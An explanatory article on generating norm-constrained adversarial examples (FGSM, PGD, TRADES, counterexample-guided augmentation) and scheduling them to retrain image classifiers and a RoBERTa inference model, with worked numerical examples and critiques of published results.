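# Generating constrained adversarial examples and scheduling them to retrain neural networks

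## Adversarial examples and retraining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model makes an error even though the correct answer has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs that an image classifier had recognised, and the classifier labelled the altered versions "ostrich". A relatively large share of these examples also misled other networks trained with different settings or on different data.

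An obvious defence against adversarial examples is to retrain the network on them with their correct labels. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) calls this the most effective defence in practice. It also notes that the defence fell well short at the time, with accuracy under attack around 90% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and around 45% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. How well retraining works depends a good deal on how the trainer makes the altered inputs, how far they may depart from the originals, and when in training they appear.

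### Limits and measurements

The perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to an input, measured by a norm, which turns a set of changes into one number. Most of the experiments below use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. On images with pixel values from 0 to 255, a common limit is 8, so each colour value may rise or fall by at most 8.

The limit on how much an input may be altered has to be small enough that its correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, on pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. The limit matters as much for training as for testing, because each altered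 input keeps the label of the original and nobody relabels it by hand. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compare this to replacing a human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. If the limit is too large, the copied label is wrong, and retraining teaches the network to predict it.

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are used throughout the subject. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack and perturbation limit. The attack has to be named because a weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst alterations within the limit.

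### The objective of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples that the trainer generates afresh against the current model. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, x an input drawn with its label y from the data D, and δ the change to that input. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximization holds the network fixed and finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, which is the problem of attacking the network. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make the loss on those worst inputs, averaged over the data, as small as possible. When ε is zero, the inner maximization disappears and ordinary training remains.

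For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a reasonable cost, so in practice an attack supplies an approximate answer.

### Two attacks and a worked example

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient for each feature indicates whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign, moving every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Implementations then clip the result to the valid range of the data, such as 0 to 255 for pixels, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

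A linear classifier with three features is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let its weights be (2, −1, 0.5) and its bias −0.7, and let it answer "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), whose correct label is positive, has the score

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.3.

With ε = 0.1, the first and third features must fall to lower the score, and the second must rise because its weight is negative. The altered input is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and its score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.05, so the label flips. The score drops by 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5. Any limit above 0.3 / 3.5, or about 0.086, is therefore enough to flip the label.

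The same sum shows why inputs with many features are so vulnerable. Each feature moves by no more than ε, but the effects on the score add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this near-linear accumulation is also the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks. Random noise of the same size rarely pushes every feature in the harmful direction. In the three-feature example, only one of the eight ways to move every feature up or down by exactly 0.1 flips the label. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on randomly perturbed images, its error rate on FGSM examples stayed at 86% to 90%, about the same as with no defence. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

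Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with several smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ limit, this means reducing any feature's change that exceeds ε to ε. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, and PGD-20 takes 20 steps. With α = 0.04, the example runs as follows.

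| Stage | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.30 |
| After step 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.36) | 0.16 |
| After step 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.32) | 0.02 |
| Step 3, before projection | (0.38, 0.32, 0.28) | −0.12 |
| Step 3, after projection | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | −0.05 |

On a linear classifier, PGD always reaches the same point as FGSM, given enough steps, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. In a deep network the direction changes from step to step, so the two attacks produce different examples. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation limit overfits to the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces and has no robustness against PGD. When the limit is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to be adequate.

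### Standard adversarial training

The procedure that Mądry and colleagues used is now the reference point for the field. For each batch of training data, it runs PGD from a random point inside the limit, replaces the clean inputs with the resulting adversarial examples, and updates the network on them. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. The trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. A network of the same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

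The evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. A much worse input could still exist in the region, but gradient methods would be unlikely to reach it. For the outer problem, Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that improves the min-max objective. Common network components break the smoothness assumption, and PGD finds only an approximate worst input, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

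Some small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer to every input, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. This failure is directly relevant to the order in which a network should be trained on ordinary and adversarial examples.

### TRADES

Standard adversarial training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supply one. They split the errors under attack into inputs that the model gets wrong even when unaltered and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

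$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. In the second, p is the model's list of probabilities over the labels, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ; *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses β as the weight on a KL penalty. The penalty does not involve the correct label y, so it applies when an attack changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. The attack must start from a point slightly away from x, because at x the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

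If the linear classifier turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, the probability of "positive" is 0.574 on the clean input and 0.488 on the altered one. The ordinary loss is 0.554 and the penalty is 0.015, which adds little to the total when β = 1. With β = 6 the penalty adds about 0.09, so the total loss more strongly favors a flatter prediction around the input.

Raising β therefore increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, which they suggest is probably because the task is easier.

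### Stored examples and fresh ones

Retraining changes a model, so the worst input for the old model may not be the worst for the new one. A team that generates adversarial examples once, adds them to the training data and retrains may therefore miss the new model's worst inputs.

The linear example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that retraining on the stored adversarial example (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), together with other data, ends at weights (2, 0.5, 0.5) and bias −1.05. The stored input now scores 0.05 and the clean one 0.25, both correct. But the second weight has changed sign, so a new attack lowers the second feature instead of raising it and produces (0.4, 0.1, 0.3). This input scores −0.05 and is misclassified, so the model is as easy to fool as before at the same limit.

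*Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) reports that retraining on stored adversarial examples protected against about 90% of them, but an attacker who could see the retrained model could make new ones without much difficulty. The evidence is less clear for attackers who cannot compute the model's gradients and must use examples made for another network. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compared training on a static set of examples with training against an adversary that adapts, and found that neither was definitively better against these attacks.

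Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new FGSM examples at every update and gave clean and adversarial inputs equal weight in the loss. A stored set of adversarial examples remains useful for recording past failures and checking that a repair has held, but good performance on it is poor evidence that the model has become robust.

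### Curricula

A curriculum is a rule that sets how hard the examples are at each stage of training. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defines it through weights on the training examples. Easy examples have most of the weight at the start, no example's weight ever decreases, and the variety of examples used grows until all of them have equal weight.

In one curriculum learning experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart by training first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. Test error was lowest when the network spent the first 128 of at most 256 passes through the data on the easy set. The network with the curriculum had also seen more distinct examples, so the researchers trained another on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse. They hypothesize that starting with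 an easier version of the problem guides the parameters towards a region with better solutions.

Adversarial training fits this scheme only loosely. The examples cannot be sorted in advance because each depends on the model at the moment of the attack. The trainer can instead schedule the attack, which has two separate settings. The perturbation limit fixes the region the attack may search, and attack strength is how close the attack comes to finding the worst input in that region.

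In the linear example, stopping PGD after two steps at a limit of 0.1 leaves a score of 0.02. The label holds, but a third step flips it. A complete attack at a limit of 0.05 leaves a score of 0.125, and the label holds against every permitted change. Both attacks make easier training examples than the full attack at 0.1, the first because it stops early and the second because its limit is smaller. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the effect of attack strength alone. With the limit fixed at 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20.

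It is easy to mistake an attack's nominal limit for the distance its steps can cover. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained income classifiers with a nominal limit of 0.3, using ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input. As they point out, ten such steps can move a feature by at most 0.10, so the training attack never came near the limit.

One reason to start training with weak attacks is that small networks can collapse under PGD. Another is that strong attacks early in training can reduce the final model's robustness, as *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma et al., 2019) found.

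### The order of the work

From a known failure to a tested repair, the work runs in this order:

1. Record the failures. Keep the inputs on which the model errs, with their correct labels, and group them into failure families, that is, inputs on which the model fails for the same apparent reason.
2. Set the limits. Choose a norm and an ε, or, where numerical size is a poor guide to meaning, a semantic constraint such as permitted rotations, synonyms or consistent database fields.
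3. Generate adversarial examples from the recorded failures against the current model, and throw out any whose label no longer holds.
4. Order them by deciding how attack strength, the perturbation limit or both will change over the course of training.
5. Retrain, generating again as the model changes, and watch clean accuracy and earlier repairs along the way.
6. Test on inputs that played no part in training, with attacks at least as strong as those in training, such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that serves as a common test.

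## From a known failure to a set of training examples

A recorded failure is a single input, and a network can learn the right answer to it while still failing on similar inputs. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical case, in which a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when that distance fell below 15 metres. In one scene the broken-down vehicle was orange, and the network missed the cones in front of it, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. To repair the network, a team needs many more scenes in which it fails for the same reason, each with a correct label.

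### Isolating the cause

The team should first reproduce the failure with the same model version and preprocessing. If the error comes and goes, the cause may be the simulator's timing or the way the software resizes images, in which case retraining would be the wrong fix.

The next step is to find the smallest change that still causes the failure. Suppose an attack on the linear classifier of the worked example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −0.7, caused a failure at a limit of 0.11 by turning (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) into (0.39, 0.31, 0.29), which lowered the score from 0.3 to −0.085. Restoring the third feature to 0.4 gives −0.03, which is still an error, so the third change was unnecessary. Restoring only the second feature gives 0.025, and restoring only the first gives 0.135, both correct. The failure therefore depends on the first two changes, and it persists until they shrink to 0.10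 each. In a deep network the features interact, so the order in which the tester undoes changes can affect which ones remain.

For a scene, the tester varies one property at a time. The search that found the orange vehicle could also alter the positions and orientations of all objects, the car's cruising speed and its reaction time. If the network detects the cones when the vehicle is blue, but still misses them when the orange vehicle is moved half a metre, the failure depends on colour and not on exact position. *Scenic* (2020), which introduces a programming language for describing scenes as probability distributions, starts with an image that a car detector misclassified, varies it in many directions to find the root cause, and defines a more general scenario for retraining. The retrained detector did better on its original test set, although the training set was no larger.

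Once the team knows which properties matter, it can sample new inputs that hold those properties fixed and vary everything else. Before retraining, it must confirm each label, remove near-duplicates, and set aside some whole failure families for testing. The difficulty of these steps depends on where the new inputs come from.

### Counterexample-guided data augmentation

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applies most of this procedure to a car detector. Its counterexamples, which are inputs that the model gets wrong, were newly rendered road scenes, so the limits applied to the scene's settings rather than the size of a pixel change.

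Their image generator has 14 settings, which cover the road background, the number of cars (one to three), the model and position of each, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. It pastes cars from a library of 36 onto one of 35 backgrounds. A person first marks where cars may stand on each background and how large they should look at the near and far ends of that area, and the generator scales the cars to match. Because the generator places the cars, the correct box around each one is already known and nobody has to label the image.

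The loop picks a setting, renders the image and runs the detector. A predicted box is correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars the detector finds. If either is below 0.75, the image is a counterexample and the loop stores it for retraining.

Dreossi and colleagues compared four ways of picking the settings:

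- Uniform random sampling gives every setting the same chance.
- Halton sampling follows a fixed sequence that covers the space more evenly than random points do.
- Cross-entropy sampling starts from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards settings that produced failures.
- Uniform sampling with a distance rule rejects any counterexample that lies within 0.5 of one already kept.

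The distance between two scenes is the number of backgrounds and car models that differ, plus the Euclidean distance between their numerical settings. In one example, two scenes differ only in a car's position and are 0.48 apart, so the rule would treat the second as a near-duplicate. Changing the background and a car model gives a distance of 2.0.

#### The error table

Each counterexample also becomes a row in an error table, whose columns hold the scene's settings and descriptive features such as the type of road or the colour of a car. For features without a natural order, the analysis finds the combinations that occur most often. For numerical features, it uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the failures vary most.

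In a table of 500 counterexamples, 13 combined a forest road, a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. The table is weak evidence for this because it contains only failures, so the combination may recur just because the generator often produces it.

The PCA gave high values to the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44), which they take to mean that the detector is sensitive to these features. Elsewhere they explain that a high PCA value can also mark a feature that hardly matters, because the detector fails however that feature is set. With uniform sampling, a wide spread among the failures fits the second explanation better. If the table also included scenes that the detector got right, it would help to settle both questions.

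The table can still guide the search. In 10,000 attempts, sampling only from the regions it identified produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for uniform sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Halton sampling therefore achieved most of the improvement over uniform sampling without a table, but it took about three times as long as uniform sampling to find each counterexample.

#### Results on the detector

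The detector, squeezeDet, started with 1,500 training images and scored about 98% precision and recall on 750 ordinary test images. For each sampling method, Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the training set and kept half for testing. The comparison was standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing images. These are the results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four methods:

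| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With standard augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With uniform random counterexamples | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With Halton counterexamples | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With cross-entropy counterexamples | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| With the distance rule | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| With 250 images guided by the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

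The method in the last row matches uniform sampling while adding only a third as many images, and this is the better argument for using the error table. Cross-entropy sampling raised precision but barely improved recall, perhaps because it tends to collect similar failures.

Two features of the experimental design favor the method. The test images are ones that the original detector failed on, so its score is low by construction and almost any retrained version would do better. There was also no comparison with retraining on 750 newly rendered images chosen without regard to failure, so some of the advantage over standard augmentation may come simply from adding new scenes.

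### VerifAI and the limits of simulation

VerifAI is a Python toolkit that builds this loop into a wider system for testing machines with learned parts. The user supplies a simulator, a description of possible scenes (which can be a Scenic program) and a property that should hold, such as a minimum distance from the cones. A falsifier then searches for scenes that violate the property. A team can therefore define failure by what the whole car does, which helps when nobody can specify exactly what a vision network should output.

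VerifAI offers passive samplers, such as uniform and Halton sampling, which ignore earlier results, and active ones, such as cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimization, which use them. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues recommend passive samplers for building diverse training sets and active samplers for quickly finding more failures like those already found. To choose images for retraining, VerifAI can draw rows at random from the error table, select the rows most similar to one another, or generate new scenes from the PCA. It treats the simulator as a black box, so a team can connect the one it already uses.

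All the training and test images in the detector experiment came from one generator. Dreossi and colleagues did this so that differences between data sources would not confound the comparison, and they leave real photographs to future work. The results therefore do not show whether retraining on generated images improves detection on real roads. Some failures may occur only because the cars are pasted in, and retraining on those would fix a problem that does not arise in photographs. The search also cannot find failures that depend on anything outside the 14 settings, such as rain on the lens.

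### Choosing failure modes with a bandit

A good search can return more failures than a team wants to train on. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a policy to choose among them. Their task is natural language inference, in which a model labels a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither (the neutral label). They repair RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset.

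A larger language model receives a premise, an intended label and a few similar examples, and writes a new hypothesis. The pipeline discards every hypothesis that RoBERTa classifies correctly, then keeps only those to which three other language models all give the intended label. This second filter is necessary because the writing model, unlike the image generator, can get the label wrong. In one published sample, the model was asked for a neutral hypothesis about a woman looking towards a valley and wrote that she "is looking at something", which the premise entails. For each way of retrieving similar examples, about 6,000 to 6,600 of roughly 30,000 candidates passed both filters. No human checked them, so an error shared by all three judging models would pass.

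The pipeline next clusters the valid failures by similarity, and each cluster stands for a failure mode, much like a failure family. A contextual bandit chooses among the clusters. This is a learner that sees a description of each option, picks some, and observes a reward only for what it picked. The description here includes the cluster's size, RoBERTa's average loss on it, and how different it is from clusters chosen before. After RoBERTa has trained on the chosen clusters, mixed with original data, the policy receives the reward

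$$G = \Delta_{\text{rob}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\frac{n}{B}$$

Δ_rob is the gain in accuracy on a validation set of hard examples, and Δ_forget is the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation data, or zero if there is none. The last term divides the number of adversarial examples used, n, by the budget, B. The two β weights set how much forgetting and the number of examples used reduce the reward. If accuracy on the hard set rises by 3 points, ordinary accuracy falls by 1 and β_f is 2, the reward is 1 point before the last term is subtracted.

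Two details weaken this signal. Every cluster chosen in a round receives the same reward, so one retraining cannot show which of them helped. The sampling rule also fills the whole budget whenever the chosen clusters contain enough examples, which keeps n/B close to 1 and prevents the cost term from influencing which clusters the policy selects.

Kazoom and colleagues compare the bandit with simpler ways of choosing. *VAULT*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), allows another comparison, because its pipeline generates and validates failures in the same way but has no clusters or bandit.

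| Failures used for retraining | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| Random clusters | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| Individual failures, no clusters | 90.85% | 78.20% | 69.10% |
| Clusters chosen by the bandit | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |
| VAULT, no clusters or bandit | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |

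ANLI is a set of examples that people wrote to fool models, and MultiNLI covers many kinds of text. The 2026 comparison reports that the bandit beats the best simple rule by 1.6 to 2.5 points, but the preprint had already reported the same accuracies, to two decimal places, without the bandit. The results for every mixing ratio also match. Models trained on differently chosen data would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The baselines are also inconsistent. Paraphrasing the training data gives the same network 84.73% on SNLI in one table and 90.72% in another.

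The evidence for training on targeted failures in general is somewhat stronger. Training on GNLI, a synthetic set of about 685,000 untargeted examples, gave scores of 89.42%, 77.07% and 57.61% on the three tests, well below the scores from training on a few thousand validated failures. That result does not depend on the bandit, whose own contribution remains unproven.

#### The mixing ratio

Both papers also vary the ratio of original to adversarial data. With the best retrieval method, SNLI accuracy was 90.54% after training on adversarial examples alone, 90.78% at a ratio of 1:1, and 92.60% at 1:4, the most extreme ratio tested. It is unclear whether the 1:4 mix contains more original or more adversarial data. Kazoom and colleagues define it as one original example for every four adversarial ones, but also call the same setting a generated-to-original ratio of 1:4. *VAULT* contains the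 same contradiction. For the 6,637 failures that one retrieval method yielded, the first definition requires about 1,660 original examples and the second about 26,500, so nobody can reproduce the training mix as described.

The stated reason for mixing in original data is to keep the model from forgetting its original task. But training on adversarial examples alone left SNLI accuracy two points above the starting model's, so this experiment shows no forgetting on SNLI. It does suggest that original data helps. Accuracy was highest at the end of the tested range, so the best ratio may lie beyond it.

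### Why stored examples lose value

An attack targets particular weights, so the stored example in the linear case was not the retrained model's worst input. Retraining makes this mismatch likely because it directly lowers the loss only at the stored points, not in the rest of the permitted region.

The car detector shows the same effect with rendered scenes. Dreossi and colleagues repeatedly generated counterexamples against the latest detector and retrained it. After the first retraining, the detector reached 82% precision and 92% recall on held-back failures of the original model, but only 59% and 84% on failures generated against itself. After the second retraining, it reached 82% and 92% on that newer set, but only 53% and 70% on a third set.

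Each new set contains only images that the latest detector got wrong, so these drops look worse than they are. Search time is a better sign of progress. Finding the first three sets took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the fourth search was abandoned after more than 50. Failures had become rarer, which the stored images could not have shown. Accuracy on the original test set rose slightly over the same rounds.

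### When examples from other models help

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that generating examples against the current model also has a weakness. The attack follows a gradient that depends on the model's weights, so if the attack takes a single step, training can lower the loss by making that gradient misleading. The attack then produces weak examples.

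They found this in Inception v3, an image classifier that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, against a one-step variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label the model considers least likely. This attack reached 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained model misclassified 26.6% of images under the one-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%, higher than under an attack with two gradient steps, which showed that the model's gradients near the original image were a worse guide than a random direction.

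One remedy is to use a strong multi-step attack such as PGD, but this takes a lot of computation. Ensemble adversarial training instead makes some of the examples against other models, whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, it randomly picks either the model in training or one of the fixed models, and replaces half of the batch with adversarial examples made against the model it picked. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, and training does not weaken the examples made against the fixed models.

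| How Inception v3 was trained | Error on clean images | Error under one-step attack on itself | Worst error on transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step attack on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Plus two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Plus three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The transferred examples came from models not used in training. Adding a third fixed model improved resistance to them by only 0.6 points, so Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to separating the attack from the model being trained, and little to greater variety. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. Against attackers who know the weights and use stronger attacks, the ensemble models did about as badly as the model trained only against itself.

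One of the fixed models was an undefended Inception v3, the same design as the model in training. Examples generated against old weights can therefore still be useful if they cover the whole training set and are used alongside fresh examples. They help most when the expected attacker cannot see the current weights or when the team has only enough compute for a one-step attack.

### Repairing an instance and repairing its family

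If the cone detector detects the cones in the crash scene after being retrained on it, the team has fixed that one failure, but the network may have learned only that this arrangement of pixels contains cones. To show that it has fixed the whole family of similar failures, the team needs to test the network on new scenes with cones in front of orange vehicles, at positions and in lighting absent from training. The test scenes should also include orange vehicles with no cones nearby, because a network that detects cones beside everything orange would pass the other tests.

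The team can use families it held back from training to test whether the network has improved more broadly. If cones in front of a brick wall were a separate known failure that the team never trained on, improvement there would suggest that the network had become better at detecting cones in general. The car-detector experiments do not include such a test, since their training and test failures came from the same samplers. ANLI and MultiNLI test RoBERTa on new data, but do not show whether it improved on a failure mode that retraining left out.

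A failure family is also only a guess that its members share a cause. If retraining fixes half of the held-back members but not the rest, the family probably combines two faults, and the team should split it and isolate each cause again.

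## Generating examples under a norm constraint

The car-detector experiments changed a scene's settings and rendered it again. Many recorded failures have no generator and consist only of a single photograph or a row of numbers. The usual way to get more training examples from such a failure is to change the input's values directly and limit the size of the change. Which changes the limit allows depends on the norm used to measure their size.

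### Three ways to measure a change

The limits so far have used the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one feature. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each feature separately, so an attacker can change every feature by the maximum amount. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, changing one feature reduces how much the others can change.

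For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) has a score of 0.3. These are the smallest changes that bring the score to zero, so any limit slightly above them flips the label:

| Norm | Smallest limit | Change to the three features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 / 3.5 = 0.086 | (−0.086, +0.086, −0.086) |
| ℓ2 | 0.3 / 2.29 = 0.131 | (−0.114, +0.057, −0.029) |
| ℓ1 | 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 | (−0.15, 0, 0) |

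The divisors are the sum of the absolute weights, the Euclidean length of the weights and the largest absolute weight. Limits are not comparable across norms. For example, the ℓ∞ change in the first row has an ℓ1 size of 0.257, which exceeds an ℓ1 limit of 0.15.

In a photograph, an ℓ∞ attack typically adds a faint, noise-like texture to the whole picture. An ℓ2 attack is stronger where the network is sensitive and almost invisible elsewhere. An ℓ1 attack tends to leave scattered, strongly coloured dots. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker switch twelve of them from 0 to 1, or move all of them by about 1/255. A common ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker move all of them by 8/255, which gives a change with an ℓ1 norm of 96 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74.

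### Projecting back onto the limit

PGD needs a projection after each step, and the projection differs by norm:

- For ℓ∞, cut any feature's change that exceeds ε back to ε.
- For ℓ2, if the change is longer than ε, multiply the whole change by ε divided by its length. The direction stays the same.
- For ℓ1, if the absolute changes add up to more than ε, reduce each of them by the same amount τ and set to zero any that would pass zero. Choose τ so that the remaining changes add up to ε.

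Suppose a step along the gradient has produced the change (−0.12, 0.06, −0.03) and ε is 0.1 in each norm.

| Norm | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.10, 0.06, −0.03) | 0.025 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.071 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.08, 0.02, 0) | 0.12 |

In the ℓ1 case, the three changes add up to 0.21, and the total must fall by 0.11. Splitting the reduction equally would take 0.037 from each, which is more than the third change, so the third goes to zero and the other two shrink by 0.04 each.

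The ℓ∞ limit allows a worse input than this result, because the second and third features can still move. Moving them to the limit would bring the score to −0.05. An ℓ∞ attack therefore steps along the sign of the gradient, which moves every feature by the same amount. An ℓ2 attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the feature with the largest gradient, and here it would reach a score of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the projected gradient step.

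After the projection, the attack clips the result to the valid range of the data. For ℓ∞, this gives the nearest point that satisfies both the norm constraint and the range. For ℓ2 and ℓ1, the clipped point still satisfies both, but clipping can leave part of the norm budget unused. If an input's first feature were 0.05, the ℓ2 attack in the first table could lower it by only 0.05 of the planned 0.114, and the attack would have to use the remaining budget on other features. This affects ℓ1 attacks most because they concentrate large changes on few features.

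A common mistake is to apply ε after the software has rescaled the pixels, without rescaling ε too. If preprocessing divides each pixel by a standard deviation of 0.25, a limit of 8/255 becomes about 0.125 in the new units, and a team that keeps 8/255 trains at a quarter of the intended limit.

### Choosing the limit

The limit has to be large enough to reproduce the failure and small enough to preserve the label. The failure isolated earlier in the linear classifier needed changes of 0.10 to two features, and no attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 can flip that input.

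The distance between inputs with different labels gives one upper bound on ε. Suppose the training data also contains (0.36, 0.34, 0.26), correctly labelled negative. It differs from the positive input by 0.14 in every feature, so the point halfway between them is 0.07 from each. With ε = 0.1, that point lies in both permitted regions, and the network can be trained on it as positive in one batch and negative in the next. To avoid this, ε should stay below half the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs.

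That check misses altered inputs whose meaning has changed but that aren't close to any training example. For example, if the top bar of a handwritten 7 covers ten white pixels on a black background, an attack with an ℓ1 limit of 10 or an ℓ2 limit of 3.2 can erase the bar, leaving a 1 that is still labelled 7, whereas an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 only allows it to dim the bar from 1 to 0.7. The surest check is to have people label a sample of inputs altered at the full limit, without seeing the original labels.

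A larger limit also makes the task harder to learn. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against ten-step PGD and tested each network at the limit used to train it. Robust accuracy was about 50% at 8/255 and 31% at 16/255.

### Steps, starting points and restarts

The steps should add up to more than the limit, because the gradient may change direction along the way. In Rivas and Frank's training attack, the total did not exceed the limit. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used ten steps of 0.007 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, for a total of 0.07, a little over twice the limit. Very large steps are also a problem because under ℓ∞ they jump from one corner of the region to another and skip the points between.

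More steps make stronger examples, at the cost of a forward and a backward pass each. Zheng and colleagues measured the exchange for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Attack steps in training | Robust accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3% | 435 minutes |
| 3 | 41.4% | 785 minutes |
| 5 | 43.6% | 1,140 minutes |
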